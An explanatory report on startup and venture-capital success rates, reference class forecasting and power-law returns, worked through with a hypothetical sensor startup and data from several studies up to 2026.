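# Startup success rates and the choice of reference class for bets on transformative technology

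## Base rates, reference classes and the meanings of startup success

A startup is a young company that aims to grow fast, usually with a new product and money from outside investors. Most startups fail or return little, and a few return enormous sums. Founders, investors and people weighing a job offer use that record to judge a particular company. Some forecasters also use it to judge much larger bets on projects to develop transformative technology. Such technology changes the economy or society at least as much as electricity did. Artificial intelligence is the main current example.

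People usually begin by asking how likely a particular startup is to succeed. Suppose two engineers start a company called Saltmere to sell underwater sensors to fish farms. Nobody can say how likely Saltmere is to succeed without first deciding what counts as success, which other companies to compare it with, and how long to wait before counting. In *Why Startups Fail*, the Harvard Business School professor Tom Eisenmann (2021) puts the share of startups that fail at two thirds, three quarters or 90%, depending on how one defines a startup and a failure.

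Startups often take many years to be sold, list on a stock market or shut down. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) covers 157,669 American companies with venture funding, founded between 1987 and 2025. Nearly half of them, 75,100, had not yet reached any of those endings. Those that had took 8.1 years on average, but that figure leaves out the slow ones. After allowing for companies still running, the economists estimated that about 6.2% reach an ending each year, which makes the average wait 16.1 years. At that rate, nearly three quarters of a group of new companies would have no result after five years, and more than a quarter would have none after twenty. A five-year forecast for Saltmere should therefore put most of the probability on no sale, listing or shutdown.

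### Base rates and the outside view

A reference class is the group of past cases to which someone compares a new case, and a base rate is the share of that group that had a given outcome. If 30 of 100 earlier sensor makers were sold within ten years, the base rate of a sale within ten years is 30% for that class. Saltmere makes sensors, but it is also a hardware company, a company with two founders and a supplier to fish farms. Each of those classes has its own base rate, and there is no universally accepted rule for choosing among them. This is called the reference class problem.

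A forecaster who starts from how similar past cases turned out takes the outside view. The inside view builds the forecast from the details of the case at hand, which for Saltmere would be the accuracy of the sensors, the founders' contacts among fish farmers and the orders already on the books. (Some writers use the same two terms for a first-person and a third-person perspective, and EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes proposals to drop them for that reason. In forecasting the meaning is the narrower one.)

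The distinction came from a school textbook project that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he gathered a team in Israel to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. The team continued anyway and took eight years to finish the book, which nobody ever used.

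Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own guess, but he had never connected it to his forecast, which was as hopeful as the others. The close match between his seven to ten years and the actual eight proves little, and Kahneman calls it a fluke. Kahneman's case for the outside view is more general. A plan can go wrong in many ways, each too unlikely to foresee. This team lost time to divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. A forecaster who adds up the steps of the plan leaves out all such delays, while the finishing times of other teams already include them.

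Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky turned the idea into a procedure in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the American defence research agency. They separate singular information, which concerns the case itself, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases came out. For a new novel, the author and the plot are singular information, and the sales of novels in general are distributional. To predict the novel's sales, the publisher picks a class of comparable books and finds the average and spread of their sales. The publisher then guesses the novel's sales from the manuscript, estimates how well such guesses usually predict sales, and moves the guess toward the class average, going further if they predict poorly.

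In one worked example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category where the average is 4,000. He believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so his 80% becomes 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect foresight. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. A publisher who scores 0 should forecast 4,000 for every manuscript.

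An expert might well object that a procedure like this will almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly naming many others as exceptional. They thought that in most situations the few correct predictions don't justify the many wrong ones. That judgment is less obviously right for a venture investor, who loses at most the stake on a wrong pick and may multiply it many times on a right one. Kahneman and Tversky also said that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically.

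The version in common use is shorter. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes reference class forecasting in three steps:

1. Choose a group of similar past projects.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that group.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing a group that is broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. In the publishing example, the same author's earlier books are the natural comparison, but the new book's sales may well fall outside their range. Hardcover novels as a whole provide a reliable distribution but are too unlike the new book for a close comparison. Kahneman and Tversky lean toward books on the same topic.

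Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's records had overrun their cost forecasts by 44.7% on average, and none of the several hundred earlier transport forecasts that he and his colleagues had reviewed used a reference class. The British government adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg expects the method to help most when a project is new to the people running it but common elsewhere. That probably describes Saltmere, whose founders have never built a hardware company, though many other people have. He concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable class is harder to find when the technology itself is unfamiliar.

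People neglect such statistics even when they have them. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* traces this to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique, which it also links to two opposing errors. People make overly optimistic forecasts because they base them on their plans, and they are too cautious about risk because they consider one gamble at a time and overlook how gains and losses offset each other over many gambles.

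### How venture capital works

A forecast for Saltmere also needs an outcome, and with startups a good deal turns on who gets paid, and in what order.

A venture capital firm raises a fund, mostly from outside investors such as pension funds and endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. It usually gets its money back only at the exit, when the startup lists on a stock market, is sold or shuts down. Until then the startup sells new shares in rounds, usually starting with a small seed round, followed by Series A, Series B and so on.

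In each round, the company and its investors agree on a pre-money valuation *v*, which is what the company is worth before the new money arrives. If the investors put in *d*, the post-money valuation is *v* + *d*, and the new investors own *d*/(*v* + *d*) of the company. Existing shareholders keep *v*/(*v* + *d*) of their former percentage, a reduction called dilution.

Suppose Saltmere raises $5 million at a pre-money valuation of $20 million, then $15 million at $60 million, then $40 million at $160 million. It sells a fifth of the company in each round, so the founders' stake falls from 100% to 80%, then 64%, then 51.2%. On paper they are much richer, since 51.2% of a $200 million company is about $102 million. Real founders usually keep a smaller share, because employees and early backers also hold stock. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026), which draws on rounds from 2021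 through 2025, puts the median founding team's stake at 56% after the seed round, 36% after Series A and 16.1% at Series C. Saltmere's valuations are fairly modest for 2026. The median Series A in the second quarter had a pre-money valuation of $80 million, according to *The Entrepreneurs Report* (2026), a survey of financings by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The founders may receive less than 51.2% of the sale price despite owning 51.2% of the shares, because venture investors normally buy preferred stock. This stock carries a liquidation preference, which means that in a sale the investors collect before the holders of common stock, who are mainly founders and employees. A "1x" preference entitles investors to the sum they put in. If the stock is nonparticipating, they must choose between taking that sum and converting to common stock, which pays a percentage of what is left after the preferences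 are paid. The preference can absorb the whole price in a poor sale, but it has no effect in a very good one because all the investors convert.

These terms are nearly universal. Cooley's *Record $85.7 Billion Invested; Up Rounds Remain Strong* (2026), from another law firm, reports a 1x preference in 95.8% of second-quarter deals and nonparticipating stock in 96.4%. Some late investors also get a senior preference, which means they are paid before earlier investors as well as the founders. Wilson Sonsini found that term in 16% of Series B and later financings in the first half of 2026.

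### Five meanings of success

"Success" can refer to any of these outcomes:

- The business still operates. This needs a date, and also a rule for companies that go quiet. Azevedo and colleagues infer a shutdown when they see no funding activity for at least five years, which could sweep in a firm that lives contentedly on its own revenue.
- The owners sell or list the company for more than zero.
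- The investors profit. Getting the money back is not enough. Cambridge Associates, an investment firm whose figures Fortune (2017) reported, counted a company as a failure if it returned to investors what they had put in or less.
- The founders profit, in the sense that the exit pays them something for their shares. A stricter version would subtract the salary they gave up along the way.
- The company becomes an outlier success: a listing or sale valued above $500 million, or more than $500 million raised.

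Saltmere has raised a total of $60 million from investors. Suppose the investors' liquidation preferences are 1x and nonparticipating, and all three rounds rank equally. Here are four situations the company might be in nine years after its founding.

| Saltmere after nine years | Still operates | Sold or listed above zero | Investors profit | Founders profit | Outlier success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
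| Independent, no exit | Yes | No | Not yet | Not yet | No |
| Sold for $50 million, buyer keeps the product | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sold for $70 million, buyer closes the product | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Listed at $600 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the $50 million sale, the investors have a claim to $60 million, so they take everything and still lose about 17 cents on the dollar. The founders own more than half the company but receive nothing. The press would still report a $50 million sale. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that founders as a group get nothing in 19% of sales and listings, despite the apparent success.

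At a sale price of $70 million, no investor would gain by converting to common stock. The investors get back their $60 million, with no profit after years of waiting, and the founders get the remaining $10 million, or $5 million each before tax. The buyer wanted the engineers and shuts down the sensor business. Someone counting surviving businesses would record a failure, and so would the investors, despite the founders' gains.

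Eisenmann's shorthand for failure is that a startup's early investors did not make money, or never will. One reason he looks at investors rather than founders is that the founders are often gone. By Series D, he says, only 40% of venture-backed startups still have a founder as chief executive. Another is that founders are paid after the early investors, so if those investors made nothing, the founders made nothing either. The $70 million sale is a narrow exception to the second argument, because such cases occur only when the price covers the preferences and not much more.

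Treating "the founders" as a group can also hide differences in how individual founders fared. Azevedo and colleagues checked the share registers of 1,300 companies at the time they went public and found no shares for 39% of the people whom databases list as founders. Some had left early with little. Others may have sold earlier at a good price, or held stakes that the filings did not have to disclose, so the figure probably overstates how many missed out.

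A company can pass the outlier test, the hardest of the five, on funds raised alone, so passing it does not guarantee that anybody made money. Better Place, which built charging and battery-swapping stations for electric cars in Israel and Denmark, raised $900 million, and Eisenmann includes it among his cases of failure.

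## How often new ventures succeed

### New businesses of every kind

The broadest group with good records is new American businesses with employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks new business establishments from March to March. An establishment is a single place of work, such as a shop or a factory, and one firm may own several. Of the private establishments that were new in March 2013, 79.6% were still operating a year later, 50.6% after five years and 34.7% after ten.

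New ventures are most likely to close in their first year. In the 2013 group, 20.4% closed in the first year, 13% of the survivors closed in the second, and 8% of those that lasted nine years closed in the tenth.

These rates were much the same two decades earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) covers 569,419 establishments, of which 79.6% lasted one year, 49.6% five years and 33.6% ten. Recessions have a fairly small effect. Fairlie's *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (2026) puts one-year survival at 75.2% in 2009, the low point of the Great Recession, 79.4% in 2019 and 77.9% in 2025. Among businesses that opened in March 2019, a year before the pandemic, 51.6% were still running five years later, according to Axios' *Indiana startups survive longer than average* (2025). A forecast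 of 50% five-year survival would have been within two points for the 1994, 2013 and 2019 groups.

Survival rates vary more by industry than by starting year. Among establishments that opened in 2013, 50.5% of those in farming, forestry, fishing and hunting were still open after ten years, compared with 43.6% in manufacturing, 29.1% in information and 24.5% in mining, oil and gas. Leisure and hospitality, the sector that includes restaurants, does only slightly worse than average, despite restaurants' reputation for closing early. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *New business establishments* (2005) gives the sector a survival rate of 65% after two years and 44% after four.

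More businesses probably close in their first months than the March figures show. A business enters the count only if it survives to its first March, according to the Utah Department of Workforce Services' *Establishment Turnover in Utah* (2025), so one that opens in April and closes in January never appears. Knaup found in *Characteristics of Survival* that 13% of the establishments that opened in the second quarter of 1998 were gone within six months, and that about 60% remained after two years. The March counts show two-year survival of 68% for 1994 and 69% for 2013. Missing closures may not explain the whole gap, because the restaurant comparison, which covers only new firms with a single establishment, implies a two-year average slightly above 65%.

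### Why a closed business has not always failed

The bureau tracks whether a business has employees, which is at best a rough guide to whether it failed. Poleg's *Old/New* explains that the bureau counts an establishment as closed if it had employees in one March and reported none the next. That would include a business whose owner retires, one whose owner lets the last employee go and carries on alone, and Saltmere after the $70 million sale that paid its founders.

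Popular summaries often treat closures as failures. *Small Business Failure Rates in 2024* (Van Dyke, 2025) disputes the belief that half of all businesses fail in their first year and puts the figure at 20.4%, but that is the share that closed. The article also presents its figures as 2024 data, although they match those of the 2013 group to the decimal.

Closing early can be a sensible decision. The economist Gustavo Manso compared the lifetime earnings of people who had tried self-employment with those of salaried workers, using a survey that followed young Americans for about three decades from 1979. According to InvestmentNews' *Who is wealthier — entrepreneurs or salaried workers?*, the self-employed earned more on average, and their lifetime earnings varied only slightly more. They stayed in business for perhaps two years on average, because people whose businesses did badly soon left.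 This suggests that many closures cost the owner little, but the result may not hold for founders like Saltmere's, because Manso's data do not separate corner shops from startups that aim to become very large.

A surviving business may also be a poor result. A business counts as a survivor as long as it has an employee, even if it pays its owner less than a job would.

Few of these businesses resemble Saltmere. The 1994 establishments opened with an average of 7.3 jobs each. In March 2025, the United States had about 9.3 million private establishments, of which 11%, or about a million, were less than a year old, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) estimates that between 2010 and 2018, roughly 5,000 American startups a year raised more than $100,000. Startups with that much outside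 money are therefore probably less than 1% of new businesses, and their odds could be very different without visibly affecting the national rates.

### Venture-backed companies

The dataset of Azevedo and colleagues is the fullest record of venture-backed companies. Its July 2026 version covers 157,669 companies and their 248,454 founders. Of those companies, 2,669 had gone public, 22,640 had been acquired, 57,260 had shut down and 75,100 were still operating.

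The economists report that 31% of exits were worth more than zero. That figure is the 25,309 listings and sales divided by the 82,569 companies that had reached any ending, so it excludes companies still running. Only 16% of all the companies in the dataset had been listed or sold.

A sale above zero is a weak test of success, because it includes "acqui-hires", in which the buyer mainly wants the staff, and sales at a fraction of what investors put in. The European Investment Fund, a public investor in venture funds, once reviewed its whole portfolio and found 709 complete write-offs, 829 sales at a loss and 527 sales at a profit. About 65% of its exits were above zero, but only about 25% made money. Azevedo and colleagues cite this study as broadly consistent with their own rate, but on the same definition the European figure is more than double theirs. Only the share of profitable sales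 is close to their rate. One possible reason for the gap is that an investor's own books include sales for token sums that a commercial database would miss or record as shutdowns.

Companies that raise more funding rounds are more likely to end with an exit value above zero. Among companies that had ended and whose exit value is known, 27% of those that raised at least one round had an exit value above zero. The share was 41% for companies that reached a third round, 53% for a fifth and 61% for a seventh. Even among the 642 companies in this group that investors had valued at $1 billion or more before the exit, 26% had an exit value of zero.

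### How 88% of founders end up with nothing

The odds for founders are worse than the odds for companies. Take 1,000 founders whose companies have ended:

1. For 810 of them, the founders as a group get nothing, because the company shut down or because investors took the whole price. This is the 81% that Azevedo and colleagues call the chance that founders are "collectively wiped out".
2. That leaves 190 founders at companies where the founders as a group get something. Of these, 39%, or about 74 people, hold no shares by the time of the exit.
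3. The remaining 116 receive a payment. They are about 12% of the original 1,000, and the other 88% receive nothing.

Shutdowns make up 69% of endings, so they account for about 690 of the 810 founders in the first step. Investors take everything in 19% of listings and sales, which adds about 60 more. Part of the remaining gap probably arises because payoff calculations exclude sales with no recorded price, which makes shutdowns a larger share of the endings that are counted.

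The economists assume a liquidation preference of 1.25 times the money invested. Saltmere's investors, who put in $60 million, could then claim $75 million, so a $70 million sale would leave the founders nothing. Under the 1x preference used in nearly all recent deals, the founders would get $10 million. The model may therefore count some founders as receiving nothing when they would in fact collect a little.

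Founders can also lose their stake before the exit. If a company's valuation falls between rounds, its earlier investors usually have a right to extra shares as compensation, and the founders' share shrinks to make room for them. The economists model the most common version of this right. Let *s* be the founders' share before the round, *u* the post-money valuation of the previous round, *v* the new pre-money valuation and *d* the new money. The founders' share after the round is

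(1 − (1 − *s*)/*P*) × *v*/(*v* + *d*), where *P* = (1 + *d*/*u*)/(1 + *d*/*v*).

Saltmere's founders hold 51.2% after a round that valued the company at $200 million. If sales collapse and the company has to raise $20 million at a pre-money valuation of $20 million, ordinary dilution would cut the founders to 25.6%. The formula, with *P* at 1.1/2 = 0.55, cuts them to 5.6%. At a pre-money valuation of $15 million the result is negative, so the founders have nothing left, even though the company is still in business and may yet find a buyer.

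The 39% in the second step is the least reliable figure. The economists measured it at companies that went public but also apply it to companies that were sold, where founders may leave more or less often. They also assume that the missing founders got nothing. That is nearly true of Ronald Wayne, who sold his stake in Apple for $800, but most of Facebook's five founders had left before it listed, and all of them became rich. If every missing founder had been paid, the share who receive nothing would be 81%, so the true share is between 81% and 88% if the other steps are right.

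### How the data mislead

Nearly half of the companies in the dataset, 75,100 in all, are censored, meaning that their outcomes were still unknown when the observation stopped. The share of companies that end above zero would be 16% if all of these eventually shut down and 64% if they all found a buyer or went public. Neither extreme is plausible, but the final share could still be well above or below 31%.

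The direction of the error is hard to judge. Listings, sales and shutdowns have come at similar average ages, between 7.4 and 7.9 years, so good outcomes don't obviously take longer. But the economists infer a shutdown after five years without funding, so the companies counted as still running are ones that investors backed fairly recently, and they may do somewhat better than those that have already ended.

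The five-year rule by itself lowers the success rate from 43% to 31%, because it supplies 24,054 of the 57,260 shutdowns. Only the other 33,206 are confirmed. The rule can also miss shutdowns, because a company that raised money three years ago and closed a year later without announcing it still counts as running.

Successful startups are also more likely to appear in the data. The main source, the data company PitchBook, draws on public filings, interviews and news reports. A startup that raises a small round and folds within a year may not appear in any of these, so Azevedo and colleagues think even 31% is probably too high.

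Hall and Woodward (2010), the earlier standard estimate of what venture-backed founders earn, concluded that almost three quarters of them receive nothing at exit. In its data, half of all exits had a value above zero. Azevedo and colleagues published a first version of their study in November 2025, eight months before the current one. Its results fall between Hall and Woodward's and those of the current version.

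| | Hall and Woodward, 2010 | Azevedo and colleagues, November 2025 | Azevedo and colleagues, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listings | 2,015 | 2,046 | 2,669 |
| Sales | 5,625 | 17,536 | 22,640 |
| Confirmed shutdowns | 3,352 | 18,424 | 33,206 |
| Inferred shutdowns | 4,220 | 9,952 | 24,054 |
| Exits above zero | 50% | 41% | 31% |
| Exits above zero, without inferred shutdowns | 70% | 52% | 43% |
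| Founders who receive nothing | Almost 75% | 84% | 88% |

The first two columns have almost the same number of listings, though the newer data cover 13 more years of foundings. The newer data have more than five times as many confirmed shutdowns, as one would expect if the older records included most of the famous successes but missed many of the failures.

Some of the change is real. Accelerators and cheaper software have led to many more small startups since the 2000s, and these may fail more often. But better coverage clearly accounts for much of the change. Hall and Woodward's older study had 22,004 companies founded between 1987 and 2008, and Azevedo and colleagues now have 34,356 from the same period.

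The revision between November and July is even harder to attribute to changes in the economy. The earlier version stopped at companies founded in 2021, and the later one adds four years. A company founded in 2022 or later can hardly have gone five years without funding by mid-2026, so practically all of the 14,102 additional inferred shutdowns must be older companies. The share of founders who receive something fell from 16% to 12%, mostly because the same economists had assembled a more complete list. A forecaster who used the 2010 figures would have estimated a founder's chance of a payout at about twice what the 2026 figures support.

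### Outlier successes

Outlier successes, which must meet a $500 million threshold, are much rarer. Chen and colleagues put the rate at 1.9% for American startups at inception, when they have typically raised between $100,000 and $4 million. They compiled this figure as a baseline for evaluating language models that predict which founders will succeed. The rate is 3.2% for companies backed by Y Combinator, an accelerator that funds startups in large batches, and 5.6% for the early investments of leading venture firms.

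The 1.9% rate is a share of about 45,000 startups founded between 2010 and 2018, or about 850 companies. The data come from LinkedIn and the startup database Crunchbase, which cover technology companies and well-known founders better than others, so the rate is probably too high for startups in general.

The time limit has the opposite effect, because some companies could become outliers after the eight years from founding that Chen and colleagues allow. They also warn that companies founded late in the period have had less time to show results. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that 6.2% of venture-backed companies reach an ending each year. At that rate, about 60% would not have reached one after eight years. The funding test partly offsets this, since it lets a company qualify without an exit.

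The larger dataset, from Azevedo and colleagues, allows a rough check. It includes values for 19,830 listings and sales, and the top tenth starts at $432 million. Fewer than 2,000 can therefore have passed $500 million, which is at most 2.4% of all the companies that had ended. The two datasets cover different groups and use different definitions, but a rate of about 2% for the average funded startup seems reasonable.

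### "90% of startups fail"

People usually repeat this saying without naming a group, an outcome or a time span. The word "startup" adds to the confusion because journalists often use it for any new business, as Axios and Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, both do. A reader can easily mistake a closure rate for shops and dental practices for the odds facing a technology company, or the reverse.

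The saying that nine in ten startups fail is close to true of ordinary new businesses only over about thirty years. Rim reports that roughly one in three lasts ten years, one in five lasts twenty and 13% last thirty. About half close within five years, which is probably the period most people have in mind.

For venture-backed companies, a 90% failure rate is too high if failure means shutting down, which accounts for 69% of the endings so far, or making no profit for investors, which was the result for about 75% of the European portfolio. It is close to the 88% of founders who get nothing at the exit. If only an outlier counts as a success, 90% is much too low, because about 98% of funded startups fall short.

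The table gives the main rates, from the broadest group to the narrowest.

| Group | What counts as success | Time span | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US establishments, latest group | Still operating | 1 year, to March 2025 | 77.9% | Fairlie |
| New US establishments, opened March 2019 | Still operating | 5 years | 51.6% | Axios |
| New US establishments, born March 2013 | Still operating | 10 years | 34.7% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
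| New US establishments, opened March 1994 | Still operating | 23 years | 18.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| US venture-backed companies founded 1987–2025 that have ended | Sale or listing above zero | Founding to exit | 31% | Azevedo and colleagues |
| The same companies | Founders as a group receive something | Founding to exit | 19% | Azevedo and colleagues |
| Individual founders of those companies | Founder receives something | Founding to exit | 12% | Azevedo and colleagues |
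| European Investment Fund portfolio | Investors profit | Investment to exit | 25% | Azevedo and colleagues |
| US startups funded at inception, founded 2010–2018 | Outlier success | 8 years from founding | 1.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| Y Combinator startups | Outlier success | 8 years from founding | 3.2% | Chen and colleagues |
| Startups backed early by leading venture firms | Outlier success | 8 years from founding | 5.6% | Chen and colleagues |

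## Why a low success rate does not settle whether a venture is a good bet

About 98% of funded startups don't become outlier successes, and most leave their founders with nothing. An investor can't decide from those rates alone whether to back a startup, because the expected return also depends on how much the rare successes pay.

### The break-even rule

The expected value of a bet is its average result over many repetitions. It equals the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. In the simplest case, a bet pays *M* times the stake with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. Each dollar staked then returns *p* × *M* dollars on average, so the bet makes money on average when *p* is greater than 1/*M*. For example, a bet that pays five times the stake needs a chance of success above 20%, and one that pays fifty times the stake needs a chance above 2%.

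The venture firm Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and its shares were worth more than $4 billion when it sold them in 2005. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) gives the return as 320 times the investment. A bet with that payoff breaks even on average if its chance of success is about 0.3%, so the investment could have been a good one even if Google had been 99% likely to fail.

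The rule doesn't account for how long the payoff takes. Money that earned 7% a year elsewhere would grow 1.7-fold in eight years, so a bet that returns fifty-fold after eight years needs about a 3.4% chance of success to break even, not 2%. The rule also assumes that every dollar is equally valuable, which suits a fund with many bets better than a founder with one.

Success rates and returns can even rank the same investments in opposite orders. *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions* (Stanford, 2026) compares what investors received from seed investments across US regions. In the South, 77.4% of seed investments returned no more than the original stake, the lowest share of any region with data. Yet the South also had the worst seed returns, at 0.7% a year. New York had the best, at 39.6% a year, although 82.5% of its seed investments failed to make a profit. New York did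 better because 7.6% of its investments returned more than ten times the stake, compared with 3.3% in the South.

The South's percentages are consistent with a sample of as few as 93 investments. If all the stakes were equal, one more fifty-fold success among 93 investments would have raised the average payoff by about half the stake, so the region's last place may be due to bad luck.

### What successful companies are worth

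Nobody knows *M* in advance, and past exits give only a rough idea of it. Azevedo and colleagues have data on 19,830 American listings and sales with values above zero, with a median of $40 million and a mean of $283 million. The top 1%, about 200 companies worth at least $3.9 billion each, account for 43% of the total value. The mean of the rest is about $163 million.

Most companies that end are worth nothing, so the mean over all endings is much lower, between $68 million and $88 million depending on what one assumes about sales with no recorded price. A forecaster could correctly answer zero if asked for the typical result and about $75 million if asked for the average.

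These figures are the values of whole companies. An investor's multiple also depends on the share price they paid and on later dilution, so a billion-dollar sale may be a poor result for someone who invested at a $900 million valuation.

### The mathematics of a power law tail

Azevedo and colleagues found that the largest exits roughly follow a power law. Among exits above some threshold *m*, the chance that an exit exceeds *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α, where α measures how quickly larger exits become rare. From 901 exits above $1 billion, they estimate that α is 1.12, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 1.19. This estimate implies that exits above $10 billion are about 13 times rarer than exits above $1 billion.

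The average exit above the threshold follows from alpha. The average of any positive quantity equals the area under the curve that gives, for each *x*, the chance of exceeding *x*. For exits above *m*, that area has two parts:

1. From zero to *m* the chance is 1, because every exit in the group exceeds these values. This part of the area is *m*.
2. Beyond *m* the chance is (*m*/*x*)^α. The area under this part of the curve is *m*/(α − 1), provided alpha is greater than 1.

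The sum is *m* + *m*/(α − 1) = *m* × α/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the second area is infinite, and so is the average.

| Alpha | Exits above $10 billion for every 100 above $1 billion | Average exit above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6.5 | $6.3 billion |
| 1.12 | 7.6 | $9.3 billion |
| 1.10 | 7.9 | $11 billion |
| 1.00 | 10 | Infinite |

The average is 75% higher at one end of the confidence interval than at the other, even though the interval looks narrow and both ends imply nearly the same number of exits above $10 billion. This is because the average depends heavily on exits too rare to appear in most samples. For payouts to individual founders above $100 million, Azevedo and colleagues estimate an alpha of 1.00, the value at which the average stops being finite.

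No company can be infinitely valuable, so the tail of the distribution has to end somewhere. In practice, an infinite average means that the average of past cases never stabilizes, because it keeps jumping whenever a new, extremely valuable company appears.

The power law is also less certain than investors suggest. Prencipe (2017), in *The European venture capital landscape*, tested it on the return multiples of European venture investments and found a thinner tail, with an alpha of 1.45 for multiples above 2.35. (The paper gives 2.45, which is the exponent for the density. The exponent for the chance of exceeding a value is 1 lower.) At 1.45, the average above a threshold is only 3.2 times the threshold. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve and the average is always finite, fitted the data about as well. Prencipe had fewer than the roughly 300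 large values needed for such a comparison.

### How one company can change the verdict

With an alpha of 1.12, exits larger than $1.7 trillion contribute 41% of the average size of exits above $1 billion. Only about one in 4,000 exits above $1 billion should be that large, so a sample of 901 would probably contain none, and its average would be too low. This seems to have happened with the 901 largest exits in Azevedo and colleagues' data. Their published totals imply an average between $3.5 billion and $5.7 billion, compared with $9.3 billion under the formula. The tail may also be thinner at the very top than the formula assumes.

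SpaceX went public in the second quarter of 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 trillion. The *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by a data company and the American venture industry's trade association, puts the total value of venture-backed exits in that quarter at $1.829 trillion. Without SpaceX, the total would have been about $129 billion. SpaceX's listing was worth more than all American venture-backed exits from 2021 to 2025 combined.

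The data of Azevedo and colleagues cannot include SpaceX at this price, because it would account for so much of the total value of the top 1% of exits that too little would remain for the other companies in that group. Adding the listing would raise the mean value of the almost 20,000 exits from $283 million to about $369 million but leave the median at $40 million.

Investors' own average returns can also depend on a single company. In Prencipe's European data, average returns peaked in 2001 because of the Italian internet provider Tiscali, and again in 2007 because of the calling service Skype. Without those two investments, the average investment that ended in 2001 or 2007 returned 1.15 or 1.37 times its cost, respectively. The time of sale also mattered. One investor sold Tiscali early and made more than 100 times its stake, while another sold 18 months later and made about 2.5 times.

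A typical venture fund has only 10 to 20 investments, according to the ECA, the European Union's auditor. About 4% of the investments in Prencipe's data returned more than five times their cost. If each investment had an independent 4% chance of doing so, 44% of funds with 20 investments and 66% of funds with 10 would have no such success. Chance alone would therefore make many competent managers look unsuccessful and some mediocre ones look excellent.

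### What investors have earned

Prencipe uses the European Investment Fund records mentioned earlier, in which about a quarter of exits counted as profitable, including sales that only recovered the original investment. About 70% of the investments lost money, 8% roughly broke even and about 20% made a clear profit.

Half of the investments returned 12% of their cost or less. The average return, weighted by the sums invested, was 1.16 times cost after inflation. Since investments lasted between five and six years, that is a gain of less than 3% a year before fund managers' fees. The few big successes made up for all the failures but left little profit.

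| Investments | Lost money | Large successes | Large successes' share of all proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| US startups first funded 1985–2009 (Kerr and colleagues) | About 55% | 6% returned over 5 times | About half |
| European investments, 1996–2015 (Prencipe) | About 70% | 4% returned over 5 times | Almost half |
| US seed investments, by region (Stanford) | 77% to 90%, including those that broke even | 5% to 11% returned over 5 times | Not given |

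Other counts fall in the same range. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, cites data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures in which almost two thirds of financings lost money and about 4% returned more than ten times the stake. The proportions barely changed when the firm repeated the count in 2019, despite years of strong markets. Wccftech's *VCs Lose a Lot of Money Hunting for the 10x Return* adds that the losing financings took only 51% of the dollars, so they were smaller on average than the rest. The largest recent count, by the investment firm StepStone, covers 126,000 deals from 2000 to 2024. Almost half lost money, and about 3% produced nearly half of all returns, according to iCapital's *Chasing outliers*.

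Estimates of the share of venture investments that lose money range from about half to nearly 90%, probably in large part because they cover different funding rounds. Stanford puts outright failure at about 40% for seed investments, 27% for Series A, 19% for Series B and 12% for Series D and later. Missing data also affect the estimates. Kerr and colleagues lacked prices for many sales and assumed those investments had returned 1.5 times their cost, though they believed most were fire sales.

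### Paying in stages

Investors rarely provide all the money at once. Kerr and colleagues explain why using the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected payoff is $100, so it loses $10 on average and nobody should fund it.

Now suppose a test can separate the more promising projects from the hopeless ones. One project in ten passes, and a project that passes has a 10% chance of success. The overall chance of success is still 1%. But a project that passes costs $110 and has an expected value of $1,000, so its expected gain is $890, and the investor can drop the other nine. Before the test, each project is therefore worth 10% of $890, or $89, and the investor should pay for the test if it costs less than that.

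Each funding round works like such a test. It gives investors the right to invest more later and the right to stop, which economists call an option to abandon. Suppose Saltmere's investors will collect $600 million if the company succeeds. The company has a 40% chance of getting past its $5 million seed round, then a 25% chance of getting past its $15 million Series A, and then a 50% chance of success after a $40 million Series B.

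| Result | Chance | Investors spend | Investors collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the seed round | 60% | $5 million | Nothing |
| Stops after Series A | 30% | $20 million | Nothing |
| Fails after Series B | 5% | $60 million | Nothing |
| Succeeds | 5% | $60 million | $600 million |

Saltmere fails 95% of the time whether investors commit the full $60 million at the start or invest in stages. They collect $30 million on average in both cases, which is half of what they spend if they commit everything at the start but double the $15 million they spend on average if they invest in stages. So the stake in the break-even rule should be the average amount spent, which may be far below the full cost of the project.

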